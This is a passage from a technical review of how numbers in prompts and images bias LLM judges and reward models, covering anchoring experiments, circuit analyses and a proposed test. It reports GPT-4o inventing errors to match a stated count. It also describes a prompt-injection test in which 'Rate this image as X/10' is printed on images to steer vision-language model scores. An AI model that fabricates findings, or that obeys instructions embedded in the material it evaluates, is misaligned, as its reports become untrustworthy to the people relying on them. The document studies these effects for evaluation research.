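A full-mark reference helps the judge apart from its score, because it answers the same question as the response and so shows what a correct answer contains. Lail and Markham's examples answer a different question, so they can show only how to use the scale. The judge also scored those examples itself. Such an example may make a judge more consistent, but it cannot correct the judge's severity, because a harsh judge would be shown one of its own harsh scores.

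An answer that earned full marks on the same question is a better reference for absolute scoring than one with a middling score. A scored example is hardly worth including when the judge is choosing among several responses and the developer already averages its scores over several calls.

Examples with yes-or-no verdicts raise a similar problem. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) showed a judge four examples of graded answers to questions about videos and varied how many of the verdicts were "yes". It describes the resulting bias as directional rather than symmetric. However, only one set of examples had a single "yes" and only one had three, so the effect of the number of "yes" verdicts is hard to separate from the effect of the particular examples.

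### A wrong number beside the same text

A cleaner experiment, reported in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026), kept the material fixed and changed only the number. Six models proofread 123 short passages, each containing three to seven errors. One version of the prompt gave an error count two higher than the true count, and another gave a count two lower.

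The error counts stated in the two prompts differed by four. The GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported counts that differed by 3.28 to 3.74. In the notation used earlier for prior scores, that is a pull $w$ of 0.82 to 0.94, where 1 would mean copying the stated count. For the two Gemini models, $w$ was about 0.04 to 0.05, though they reported too few errors regardless of the prompt.

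The models could report the number of errors stated in the prompt without finding the right ones. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no count. When the prompt said there were six, it repeated that one and made up five more. Even giving the true count improved the match between reported and actual counts much more than it improved the corrections.

This is strong evidence that a stated number can determine a model's answer, but weaker evidence of anchoring. The prompt presented the count as a fact and instructed the model to find that many errors, so a model that reported six may have been following the instruction. Yang acknowledges that the design cannot distinguish anchoring from compliance.

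### Numbers printed on images

Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, ran a similar experiment on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Six models rated the visual appeal of 700 street scenes from 0 to 10. Each image had the words "Rate this image as X/10" printed on it, where X was 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

The printed number explained between 18% and 77% of the variance in a model's scores. For three models, Shalankin also compared the ratings with ratings of the same images without any text. The standardized effects (the average change divided by a standard deviation) ranged from −2.61 to +3.35, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

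Qwen3-VL-8B was affected most. When asked for a score without reasoning, it returned the printed number every time for 2, 4, 6 and 8. It gave the clean images about 4.6 on average, so a printed 8 raised its score by 3.4 points. A printed 0 lowered it by 4.0. MiniCPM-V-4's score fell by 1.9 points with a printed 0 and rose by 1.0 with a printed 8. Gemma-4-E4B shifted least of the six models, by 0.63 points on average. Asking models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

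The printed numbers shifted scores by an average of 2.09 points, about as much as the heaviest blur, which lowered scores by 2.15 points and made the images almost unrecognizable. Shalankin describes the shifts from printed numbers as 2.5 times larger than those from severe damage to the image. That comparison is misleading because the average it uses for damage, 0.85 points, covers several levels of blur and compression, some of them mild.

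Is this anchoring? "Rate this image as 8/10" is an instruction, and a model that answers 8 may be obeying it. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection: somebody hides a command in the material that the model is supposed to process. Shalankin therefore tried other wordings on three of the models:

- "Score: X/10" had the strongest effect. With a printed 8, Qwen3-VL-4B copied the number outright.
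- "Another person rated this X/10" generally had the weakest effect. A printed 2 lowered Gemma-4-E4B's ratings by 0.28 points with this wording, compared with 0.57 for "Score: 2/10".
- "X/10" on its own had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B.

Obedience cannot fully explain the effect, since "Score: 8/10" is not a command. But the models had to return their rating in a field named "score", so the printed words may have looked like an answer already filled in. Another person's rating had a weaker effect, which suggests that the size of the number is not all that matters.

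The number is relevant in all of these wordings, since even a bare "8/10" looks like a rating. An experiment equivalent to Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune would print an unrelated number on the picture, such as a house number or bus route, and compare the ratings given with high and low numbers.

*The Silent Judge* labeled responses as dating from 1950 or 2025 and asked GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash which of two responses was better. Both models favored the responses labeled 2025. This shows that a label can bias a verdict, but not that an incidental number can anchor a score, because a date can be a sensible clue to whether an answer is outdated, and the judges chose between responses rather than giving a number that could move towards 1950.

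### The fixed opponent in pairwise benchmarks

Pairwise benchmarks also have a reference point, but it is a model instead of a number. Comparing every pair among 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0 takes 173,250 judgments. Comparing each model with one fixed opponent takes about 16,000. Many benchmarks therefore use a fixed opponent and rank the models by how often they beat it.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of the 22 models as the opponent and compared each resulting ranking with the ranking from all pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.96 when the opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, and 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest. Rankings made with very weak opponents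 also agreed poorly with the all-pairs ranking.

The choice of opponent mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst opponent to the best raised the correlation with a human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. With all pairs compared, the correlations for the best and worst of the five judges differed by 0.18.

The explanation is mostly statistical. Suppose o3 gives a better answer than both model A and model B. The judge correctly records two losses, and the benchmark learns nothing about whether A is better than B. If A beats the opponent with probability $p_A$ and B with probability $p_B$, and if the outcomes are independent and there are no ties, the two models get different verdicts with probability

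$$p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A).$$

This is 50% when both win half the time and 9.5% when both win 5% of the time. In the experiment, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also counted how decisive each win or loss was, which recovers some information. Even so, only 45% of the comparisons distinguished between two models when o3 was the opponent, compared with 61% for the best opponent, o3 Mini. Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, but a benchmark would need about 1,370 with o3, or 1,010 with o3 Mini, to detect that one model wins 55% of the informative comparisons against another.

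This effect comes from the benchmark's design and is not anchoring, although the paper calls the fixed opponent an "anchor". Anchoring is an error in a single judgment. Even a judge that made no errors would produce a poor ranking with o3 as the opponent, because information is lost when the benchmark combines the verdicts. The correct verdict also depends on the opponent, whereas the correct score for an essay does not depend on a number printed beside it.

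The judge's own errors can add to the problem. LLM judges sometimes prefer A to the opponent and the opponent to B, yet prefer B to A when they compare the two directly. A different opponent can then change the order of A and B, even when there are plenty of informative comparisons. Removing numbers from the prompt would not help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing all pairs when there are only two or three models, and otherwise choosing an opponent of middling strength relative to the models being compared.

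## Why does a number move a score, and is that always an error?

Numbers also shift language models' answers in experiments where the models estimate quantities instead of grading texts. Many of these experiments use a plainly irrelevant number, such as the result on a slot machine, so they are closer to Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment.

### Anchoring in estimates

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) told six small models that a wheel or spinner had stopped at 10 or at 65, then asked them for figures such as the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations. Each estimate was the average of all answers from 0% to 100%, weighted by the model's probability for each answer. The median estimate shift was 7.17 percentage points upward when the number was 65 rather than 10, compared with 20 points in the classic human study.

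Dividing the shift by the distance between the two numbers gives the anchoring index, which is the pull $w$ used earlier for prior scores. It is 0.13 for the models and 0.36 for the people. The comparison is loose, as Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges, because the human figure comes from one question and the models' figure from five others. The models are also old. They include GPT-2, and the largest is Llama-2-7B.

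Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models in two ways. In one test, the model said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given number, and then gave its own estimate. In the other, the question followed an unrelated statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." The table gives the share of questions on which six of the models showed a clear effect.

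| Model | After a comparison question | After an unrelated number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The slot machine had little effect on the stronger models' answers, but a comparison question still affected about a third of them. The comparison may have served as a hint. Somebody who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably thinks 2,500 is plausible, and Huang and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that models were unlikely to be able to answer. The figures for unrelated numbers are also weaker evidence than they look, because the measure counts any change in the answer, whether towards the number or away from it.

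A newer model can be more affected by a stated number than an older one. On Yang's index of sensitivity to a stated error count, GPT-5.4 scored 1.93 when the count was too low, and GPT-4o scored 0.75. The prompt presented the count as a fact, so a model that follows instructions well would score high on the index.

Anchoring seems to depend heavily on whether the model knows the answer. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B about real quantities and invented ones, such as the prices of commodities that do not exist. The anchoring index was exactly zero for the known facts and close to 1 for the invented quantities. Telling the model it was in an anchoring study made no difference. Bose calls the pattern "equally consistent with rational use of the only available signal", and a model asked about a fictional commodity does seem to have nothing else to go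 on.

Whether a model follows an anchor may depend more on its confidence than on its knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, while unconfident models follow it even when their own answers are accurate. If the same holds for judges, a number in the context will distort scores most for texts that the judge finds hard to grade.

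An experiment has to vary how trustworthy a number is to distinguish bias from sensible use of a hint. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) presents each number in two prompts, one describing it as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and the other attributing it to a reliable reference source. The number should affect a model's answer more when it is attributed to the reference source. Jhang adds that the number may reasonably have no effect in either prompt if the model can already give the exact answer. AnchorBench, a benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues that Jhang cites as the closest precedent, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

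*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) sets out 270 ways to run an anchoring test on a single model, to show that researchers who make different design choices can reach different conclusions about it. The tests vary the question, the system prompt, the distance of the anchor, the way the prompt presents the anchor, and the treatment of outliers.

### Inside the model

The experiments so far and Kapetanovic and colleagues' probe of GPT-4.1's token probabilities look only at a model's output. Researchers who have a model's weights can also look at the steps between input and output. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token, and its attention components carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

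Causal tracing identifies which hidden states affect a model's answer. The researcher runs the model on a normal prompt, then on a corrupted version that changes the answer. A third run uses the corrupted prompt but restores one hidden state, at one token and one layer, from the normal run. If this recovers much of the original answer, the model was using information in that hidden state. Repeating this for many tokens and layers produces a map of where the information is.

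Huang and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on ten questions where the model had shown anchoring. The hidden states of the anchor and of the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and they did not clearly matter more than those of the words naming the question's subject. They conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect.

The map may not support that interpretation. Once attention has carried a word's information to later tokens, restoring the word's own hidden state makes little difference, whatever the model then does with the information. So almost any word that influences the answer should show an early effect at its position.

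Owusu and colleagues looked for connections between components instead. They gave four models 100 factual questions with nine numerical options each, and put a sentence about a slot machine in front. A control prompt had a string of Xs in place of the number. They then measured how well the correct option did against the option that matched the slot machine:

$$m = \log \frac{P(\text{correct option})}{P(\text{option matching the slot machine})}.$$

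Both low and high numbers lowered $m$ in all four models. The average drop ranged from 0.12, which is negligible, to 7.10, which multiplies the odds in favor of the slot machine's number by about 1,200.

To find the connections responsible, the researchers scored each one by how much its signal differed between the two prompts and how strongly that difference affected $m$. They kept the highest-scoring connections, for instance the top 5%, and called this set a circuit. To test the circuit, they ran the control prompt, left the circuit alone, and replaced every other signal with its value from the run with the slot machine's number. If $m$ stays near its control value, the circuit accounts for most of the effect.

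Low and high numbers took effect through much the same connections. About two-thirds of the top 5% were the same, and a circuit found with low numbers worked almost as well for high ones. Circuits transferred less reliably between a base model, trained only to predict text, and its instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions. These two also shared about two-thirds of their top connections. But when low numbers were tested in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, that version's own top 5% recovered 92% of the effect, while the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. A developer who found a way to suppress anchoring inside a model would therefore have to recheck it after further training.

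The Llama circuits lay mostly in the earlier layers, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result for the same model. The Qwen circuits lay mostly in the middle and later layers, so "shallow" could describe only the Llama circuits.

It is less clear what these circuits do. The slot machine's number was one of the nine options, so a tendency to repeat a number from the prompt would look much like anchoring. But repetition cannot fully explain the results, because when Owusu and colleagues cut the options from nine to two, the estimates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved away from the number. They used nine options because they regard such short lists as unstable, but the reversal suggests that a judge choosing between two verdicts may not behave like one using a ten-point scale.

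Shalankin used a simpler method, probing, on five of the vision-language models that had rated street scenes. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts something from the hidden states at one layer. One set of probes predicted the number printed on the image, and another predicted the score the model gave the image without the number. In four of the five models, probes could fully recover the printed number by layer 12 or 14, whereas the score was easiest to predict at layers 16 to 29. Shalankin reports this gap for all five models, but in Gemma-3-4b both the number and the score were easiest to predict at layer 34.

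This is consistent with the models processing the number first and forming a rating later, when the number can still affect it. But a probe shows only that information is present at a layer, not that the model uses it there.

None of these studies traced a judge grading a text. Even a complete circuit diagram would not show whether the judge had made an error, because a judge that sensibly used an expert's score would also need connections carrying that score to its answer. Whether it should use the score depends on where the score came from and what the rating is for.

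### Explanations of human anchoring

Psychologists still disagree about why people anchor. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, described earlier, is called insufficient adjustment. According to another theory, selective accessibility, considering whether the number could be right brings to mind facts that fit it. According to a third, scale distortion, the number changes how people use the scale.

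Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested the last of these. If an anchor distorts the scale only for a moment, thinking about another number on the same scale should override the distortion. Participants compared thirteen objects with thirteen different random numbers, all on one scale, and then estimated the objects' attributes. The estimate for each object was still drawn towards the number it had been compared with, which a momentary distortion of the scale cannot explain.

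The theories suggest different tests for a judge, even if nothing in a language model resembles the human process. If a prior score distorts the scale, it should also shift the ratings of other texts the judge grades next. If the score works through selective accessibility, it should change which features of the text the judge picks out. The reviews that Preiss and Yang collected, which listed more strengths when the supplied score was higher, look like selective accessibility. But a model could also produce this pattern by setting a score first and then writing a review to match.

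### When a judge should use an earlier score

Suppose a text has true quality $q$. An earlier rater gave it the score $x_1$, and the judge's own reading of the text is $x_2$. Each equals $q$ plus an error that averages zero, and the two errors are independent, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. If the judge gives the earlier score a weight of $w$, it reports $(1-w)x_2 + w x_1$, and the error variance of its report is

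$$(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + w^2\sigma_1^2.$$

This is smallest when

$$w^{*} = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}.$$

The best weight on the earlier score is thus the judge's own error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If both variances are 1, the judge should average the two scores, which halves its error variance to 0.5. If the earlier rater is much noisier, with a variance of 4, the weight should be 0.2, and the judge's error variance falls only to 0.8. Under these assumptions, ignoring the earlier score is never the best policy.

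The formula also predicts Bose's results. When a model has learned a fact, its own estimate has almost no error, so the weight on the hint should be near 0. When the quantity is invented, the model's error is very large, so the weight should be near 1. Owusu and Feldman's finding also fits if a model gives hints less weight when its confidence is higher, because a model with high confidence in a wrong answer would then give a good hint too little weight.

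By this standard, some of the anchoring described earlier looks fairly reasonable given the information in the prompt. When GPT-4.1 rated a summary, its score rose by 0.27 for each point of prior score. That weight is correct if the earlier rater's error variance is 2.7 times the judge's own, and the prompt presented the number as a genuine rating. Because the number was actually random, the best weight was zero and anchoring made the judge's score worse, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

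In a real revision loop, the earlier score deserves less weight than the formula gives, because it was assigned to an earlier draft. If the effect of revision on quality has a variance of 2, this adds 2 to $\sigma_1^2$, and the best weight in the equal case drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The judge should also add the typical improvement to the old score, or it will mark down every successful revision.

The errors in the two scores are often correlated, since the same model may have graded both drafts. If each error has a variance of 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, averaging the scores gives an error variance of $(1+\rho)/2$. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance only falls from 1 to 0.9, so the earlier score hardly helps.

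### What it costs to combine scores twice

Developers often average several judges to reduce error. With two independent judges, each with an error variance of 1, the average has a variance of 0.5. Now suppose the second judge sees the first score and splits the difference, as the formula recommends. Its report is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, and the average of the two reports is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(x_1 + \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}\right) = 0.75\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2.$$

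The error variance of the average is $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. Seeing the first score makes the second judge's report more accurate, but it makes the average less accurate because the first reading then counts three times as much as the second. The developer would do better to use only the second judge's report, which has an error variance of 0.5.

The scores also look more reliable than they are. A developer who assumes the judges are independent can estimate their error from how much they disagree. The difference between two independent scores has a variance of 2, but here the difference is $(x_1 - x_2)/2$, with a variance of 0.5. The developer would conclude that the error variance is 0.25 for each judge and 0.125 for their average, when the true figure is five times as large.

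Severity becomes harder to detect in the same way. If the first judge is a point too harsh and the second is not harsh, their independent scores differ by a point on average, and the mean is half a point too low. If the second judge instead moves its score halfway toward the first judge's, the gap shrinks to half a point, but the mean is 0.75 points too low.

A developer can avoid all this by having each judge score the text without access to the other's score, then averaging the two or giving more weight to the better judge. Showing a judge the earlier score makes sense mainly when the judge can detect something about that score that a fixed formula cannot, for instance that the earlier rater overlooked a paragraph.

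### A test for bias

A score's shift towards or away from a number is a bias if the number is random, because a random number, like a ticket number, is no evidence of quality. The shift is also a bias if the purpose of the rating requires independence, even when the number is accurate.

| Number in the context | Random? | Independence required? | Is a shift a bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prior score that a researcher drew at random | Yes | Either way | Yes |
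| The first judge's score, when the developer will average both | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grades of other students in the same batch | No | Yes | Yes |
| An expert's score, supplied to improve one final rating | No | No | Not in itself |
| A score on a reference answer | No | No | Not in itself |

The compliance system described earlier belongs with the second row. Its old labels were not random and were right about half the time, but a second check is of little use if it repeats the first one's mistakes.

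In the last two rows, a judge can still give the number too much weight. With an expert's score, a developer can check for this by estimating both error variances on texts with trusted human scores and comparing the judge's actual weight with $w^{*}$. With a reference answer, the warning sign is scores for good and bad texts moving closer together.

The test applies to the score, not to the judge's reasoning. The shifts in Preiss and Yang's study count as errors even though the models were following instructions, because the researchers tried every possible score on each paper. Finding out whether a judge also reasons badly requires a prompt that tells it the number is random, as Jhang's does.

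A developer can apply the test to any judge by running the experiment proposed earlier, which keeps the text the same and varies the prior score shown with it from low to high. If the ratings have to be independent anyway, leaving the prior score out of the prompt is simpler.

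## Are reward models affected in the same way?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of numerical anchoring in reward models, whether they output a single number or write a critique first.

The benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven LLM judges and seven reward models for twelve biases. In one test, the prompt claimed that most people, for example 90%, preferred the worse of two responses. The judges then reversed between 9% and 44% of the choices they had previously got right. The researchers marked this test as not applicable to the reward models, presumably because they score each response separately, so a claim about "the second response" would refer to nothing.

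Reward models may well react differently from judges to a number in the prompt. A judge can copy the number or move its score towards it, but a standard reward model's output has no fixed scale, so "7 out of 10" does not correspond to any particular reward. The number could still change the reward, but only as any other added text could. Whether the change would matter depends on how the developer uses the reward.

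### When a shift cancels

Suppose that adding a number $a$ to a prompt $x$ gives a new prompt $x_a$. The reward for a response $y$ becomes

$$r(x_a, y) = r(x, y) + c + d(y),$$

where $c$ is the same for every response to that prompt and $d(y)$ varies from response to response. The difference between two rewards is then

$$r(x_a, y_1) - r(x_a, y_2) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) + d(y_1) - d(y_2).$$

The common shift $c$ cancels, so it has no effect on the Bradley–Terry probabilities. It also has no effect on best-of-n selection, in which a developer generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward.

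The common shift cancels in group-relative training too. In this method, a model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely. Each response's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) relies on this step to make rewards with different scales usable in the same training method.

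An invented example with three responses shows the difference between the two kinds of shift.

| | No number | All rewards fall by 0.8 | Only A's reward falls by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reward for B | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Reward for C | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Probability that A beats B | 62% | 62% | 43% |
| Best of three | A | A | B |
| Advantage of A | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.32 |
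| Responses with a reward above 1.0 | A, B | A | A, B |

If only A's reward falls, training encourages B more than A, even though A was better. But the same responses still pass the cut-off of 1.0, so a developer who monitored only the pass rate would not notice the change.

A common shift does matter when a developer compares a reward with a fixed cut-off. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives two examples, routing queries between models and blocking unsafe responses. It recommends an extra calibration step that converts rewards into probabilities. But if the developer calibrates on prompts without the number, the probabilities will be wrong for prompts that contain it.

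A common shift also matters when comparing responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues point out that the theory does not restrict reward-model training to pairs of responses to the same prompt. They argue that pairs from different prompts can improve the data because they tend to differ more in quality. But if only one of the two prompts contains a number, the resulting shift does not cancel out in the comparison.

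Standard training gives little protection against common shifts, which raise or lower both rewards in a same-prompt pair equally, because the loss never penalizes them. Measuring a reward model's accuracy on such pairs cannot reveal them either.

### Irrelevant text in the prompt

The closest evidence on incidental numbers comes from a test of meaningless usernames and web links. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, added these to the ends of prompts and measured how 26 reward models' confidence in the better response changed, with confidence defined as the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Of the 21 models that output a single number, 11 became significantly less confident on chat prompts when a random username was added, and 12 did when a random link was added.

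Both responses in a pair had the same username or link in their prompt, so any shift common to both cancelled out. The loss of confidence must therefore come from a shift that differed between the responses, which is more worrying because it changes the training signal.

It is hard to tell how large the loss was, because the standardized effects divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. The largest were 0.51 for usernames and 0.53 for links. A string that lowered confidence by almost exactly one percentage point on every pair would have a very large standardized effect but would rarely reverse a preference.

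Zang and colleagues also trained chat models with ten of the reward models. Reward models that were more sensitive to altered text produced chat models that did worse when training included such text, with a rank correlation of −0.88. However, they had picked five with low sensitivity and five with high sensitivity, which tends to inflate a correlation. The altered training text also included changes to the responses' style, so the result is only weak evidence about usernames or links in particular.

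### The same words on one response or both

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of short statements of identity. The paper refers to prefixes on queries, but the experiments put them at the start of responses. One reward model, built on Llama 2 7B, was trained on Reddit users' votes on legal advice. It preferred an answer that began "I am a woman" to the same answer without that statement in 98.8% of cases.

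That figure shows how consistent the preference was, but not how strong, because even a tiny difference in reward decides between otherwise identical answers. A test with two different answers measures strength better. Adding the same sentence to the worse answer reduced the model's agreement with human preferences by 18 percentage points, from about 79%.

When both answers began with the same statement, accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points for any of the five statements tested. We would expect this if most of the effect were common to both answers and cancelled out. The algebra above fits this case imperfectly, because this reward model read both answers in a single input.

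The bias seems to come mainly from the training data. Kumar and colleagues found that the underlying language models had different preferences among the statements before training, but similar ones after training on the same Reddit data. Reward models trained instead on a dataset of machine-written responses preferred answers without any such statement.

### Missing questions and altered numbers

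A number in the prompt can affect a reward model's score only if the score depends on the prompt. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models depend on it too little. They trained a reward model on conversations, then deleted increasing amounts of each conversation from the beginning. The model's accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 68.5% with 90% of the context deleted, and to 61.8% with 97% deleted.

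This does not rule out that a number would affect the model. The deletions left the end of the conversation intact. That is usually where the user's latest request is, and Dou and colleagues found that it tends to contain the information relevant to judging a response. Most of the deletions would not have removed a ticket number or an earlier score in the latest message.

Their attention measurements are not decisive either. Depending on the layer, the context received 5% to 22% of the model's attention and the response 6% to 20%. Most of the rest went to special tokens that mark where the text begins and ends. So the context received little attention, but in most layers the response received no more.

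*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares removing a question with replacing it. Its reward models estimate the probability that a solution to a math problem is correct. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Solver and reward model | No selection | Correct question | No question | Wrong question |
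|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B scoring whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B scoring each step, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Both Llama reward models still picked fairly good solutions without the question. When they were given an unrelated question, their picks were slightly worse than no selection, so the models evidently do use the prompt.

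In another test, Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each question with random ones and measured the average absolute change in reward. The new numbers changed the rewards more than removing or swapping the questions did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. This is not evidence of anchoring, because the numbers were part of the problem. If a question about 5 apples becomes a question about 9, the old solution is probably wrong and should get a lower reward. But the test shows that reward models can be very sensitive to numbers in a prompt, so an irrelevant number might also affect the reward.

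A shift common to all rewards would also do more harm here than in a Bradley–Terry model, because these rewards are supposed to be probabilities, which gives a developer more reason to apply a cut-off to them.

### Numbers in the response

Numbers in the response itself may also affect a reward model's score. The cause may be anchoring, or the model may simply have learned that good answers tend to contain numbers, whatever their values.

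Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, show how reward models pick up biases of this kind. They rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more list-like. Because rewriting can also change an answer in other ways, they rewrote the altered answers again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The choices of four reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, and in more than half for vagueness and jargon.

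The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human choices. An imbalance in the training data may partly explain this difference. When only one of two training responses contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one contained a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models appear to have turned these fairly weak tendencies into strong preferences, adding to any rater effects already in the human labels.

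In one test from their benchmark, Zhou and colleagues removed specific details, including numerical values, from the better response and added them to the worse one. The seven reward models then reversed between 8% and 38% of their correct choices.

Rewriting a response can change its reward in either direction, so not every reversal is due to bias. Across all the tests, 270 of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's correct choices became wrong, but 200 of its wrong choices became correct. A reward model's accuracy on the original pairs is also not a good guide to how often it reverses its correct choices. Two of the models were right about 83% of the time on those pairs, but one reversed 11% of its correct choices and the other 23%.

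### Reward models that write a critique first

Some reward models write an evaluation before giving a reward. These models are more like LLM judges, and the text they have just written can include an earlier score.

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a model that evaluates several responses together and writes a score from 0.0 to 10.0 for each. A second model reads this text and computes the final rewards from its hidden states just before each written score. The text before the second score includes the first score, so the first score could influence the second reward.

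In the second stage of training in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026), the model reconsiders its evaluation and gives a new score. The researchers first delete the old score but keep the reasoning. Whether or not they intended this as a safeguard, it prevents the model from copying the old number, although the model could still infer from a critique full of complaints that the score was low.

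If these models anchor as some judges do, only part of the effect will cancel. Under the earlier formula for prior scores, $s(a) = s_0 + h + w(a - s_0)$, two responses that would have scored $s_1$ and $s_2$ differ by

$$(1 - w)(s_1 - s_2).$$

The harshness $h$ and the prior score $a$ cancel out, but the gap between the two scores shrinks. With the weight of 0.27 estimated for GPT-4.1 on one summary, a gap of 2 becomes 1.46, and the Bradley–Terry probability falls from 88% to 81%. Best-of-n selection would still pick the same response, and group-relative training would undo the shrinkage when it divides by the standard deviation. But if the model rounds its scores to whole numbers, smaller gaps produce more ties, and tied responses get the same reward in training.

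### An experiment to measure both shifts

A direct test would take pairs of responses with known human preferences, leave the responses unchanged, and add one line to the prompt. For each prompt, the researcher would draw one low number and one high number at random and use them in two kinds of line:

| Line with a number | Matched line without a number |
|---|---|
| "An earlier response scored 3 out of 10." | "An earlier response received a score." |
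| "This request is ticket number 3." | "This request has a ticket number." |

The matched lines matter because merely mentioning an earlier score might change the reward. Kapetanovic and colleagues had no matched prompt with an irrelevant number, which is partly why they could not identify which part of the metadata affected GPT-4.1. Comparing the ticket line with the score line would show whether a number has to look like a rating to change the reward.

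Let $x_0$ be the prompt with the matched line, $x_a$ the prompt with the number, and $y_1$ the response that people preferred. The average shift and the change in the gap are

$$C = \frac{[r(x_a,y_1) - r(x_0,y_1)] + [r(x_a,y_2) - r(x_0,y_2)]}{2},$$

$$D = [r(x_a,y_1) - r(x_a,y_2)] - [r(x_0,y_1) - r(x_0,y_2)].$$

For example, if the rewards are 2.0 and 1.0 with the matched line and 2.7 and 1.3 with the number, then $C$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 0.4. A model with a large $C$ and a $D$ near zero would be safe for ranking responses to the same prompt, but not for applying a fixed cut-off.

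The researcher should report more than the average of $D$, because the number might widen the gap for some pairs and narrow it for others, and these effects can cancel out. The typical size of $D$ and the share of pairs whose order reverses should also be reported. These figures need a baseline, because any change of wording can shift a reward slightly. A second line without a number would provide one. Reward scales also differ between models, so dividing $C$ and $D$ by the usual spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt would make them easier to compare across models.

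The researcher could test whether the size of the number matters by adapting Zang and colleagues' permutation test. A computer would randomly swap the "low" and "high" labels within each prompt, thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled data showed a difference as large as the real one.

Each prompt has to appear with more than one number. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) regressed a reward model's rewards on features of the text, such as helpfulness, with a separate constant for each prompt. If each prompt appeared with only one number, that constant would absorb the common shift, and the regression would not detect it.

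With 500 pairs and seven versions of each prompt (two scores, two ticket numbers, two matched lines and the extra line), a standard reward model would have to compute 7,000 rewards. It needs only one run per input because it does not sample its output. A model that writes a critique would need several runs per input and one more condition, in which the researcher changes the first score the model wrote, leaves the critique unchanged, and checks whether the next reward changes.

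## How does the many-facet Rasch model separate the rater from the text?

The many-facet Rasch model (MFRM) distinguishes a harsh rater from a weak batch of texts by estimating the quality of every text and the severity of every rater together, even if each rater scored only some of the texts. Educational testers developed it for human examiners, but an LLM judge can be included as another rater.

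### Building the model

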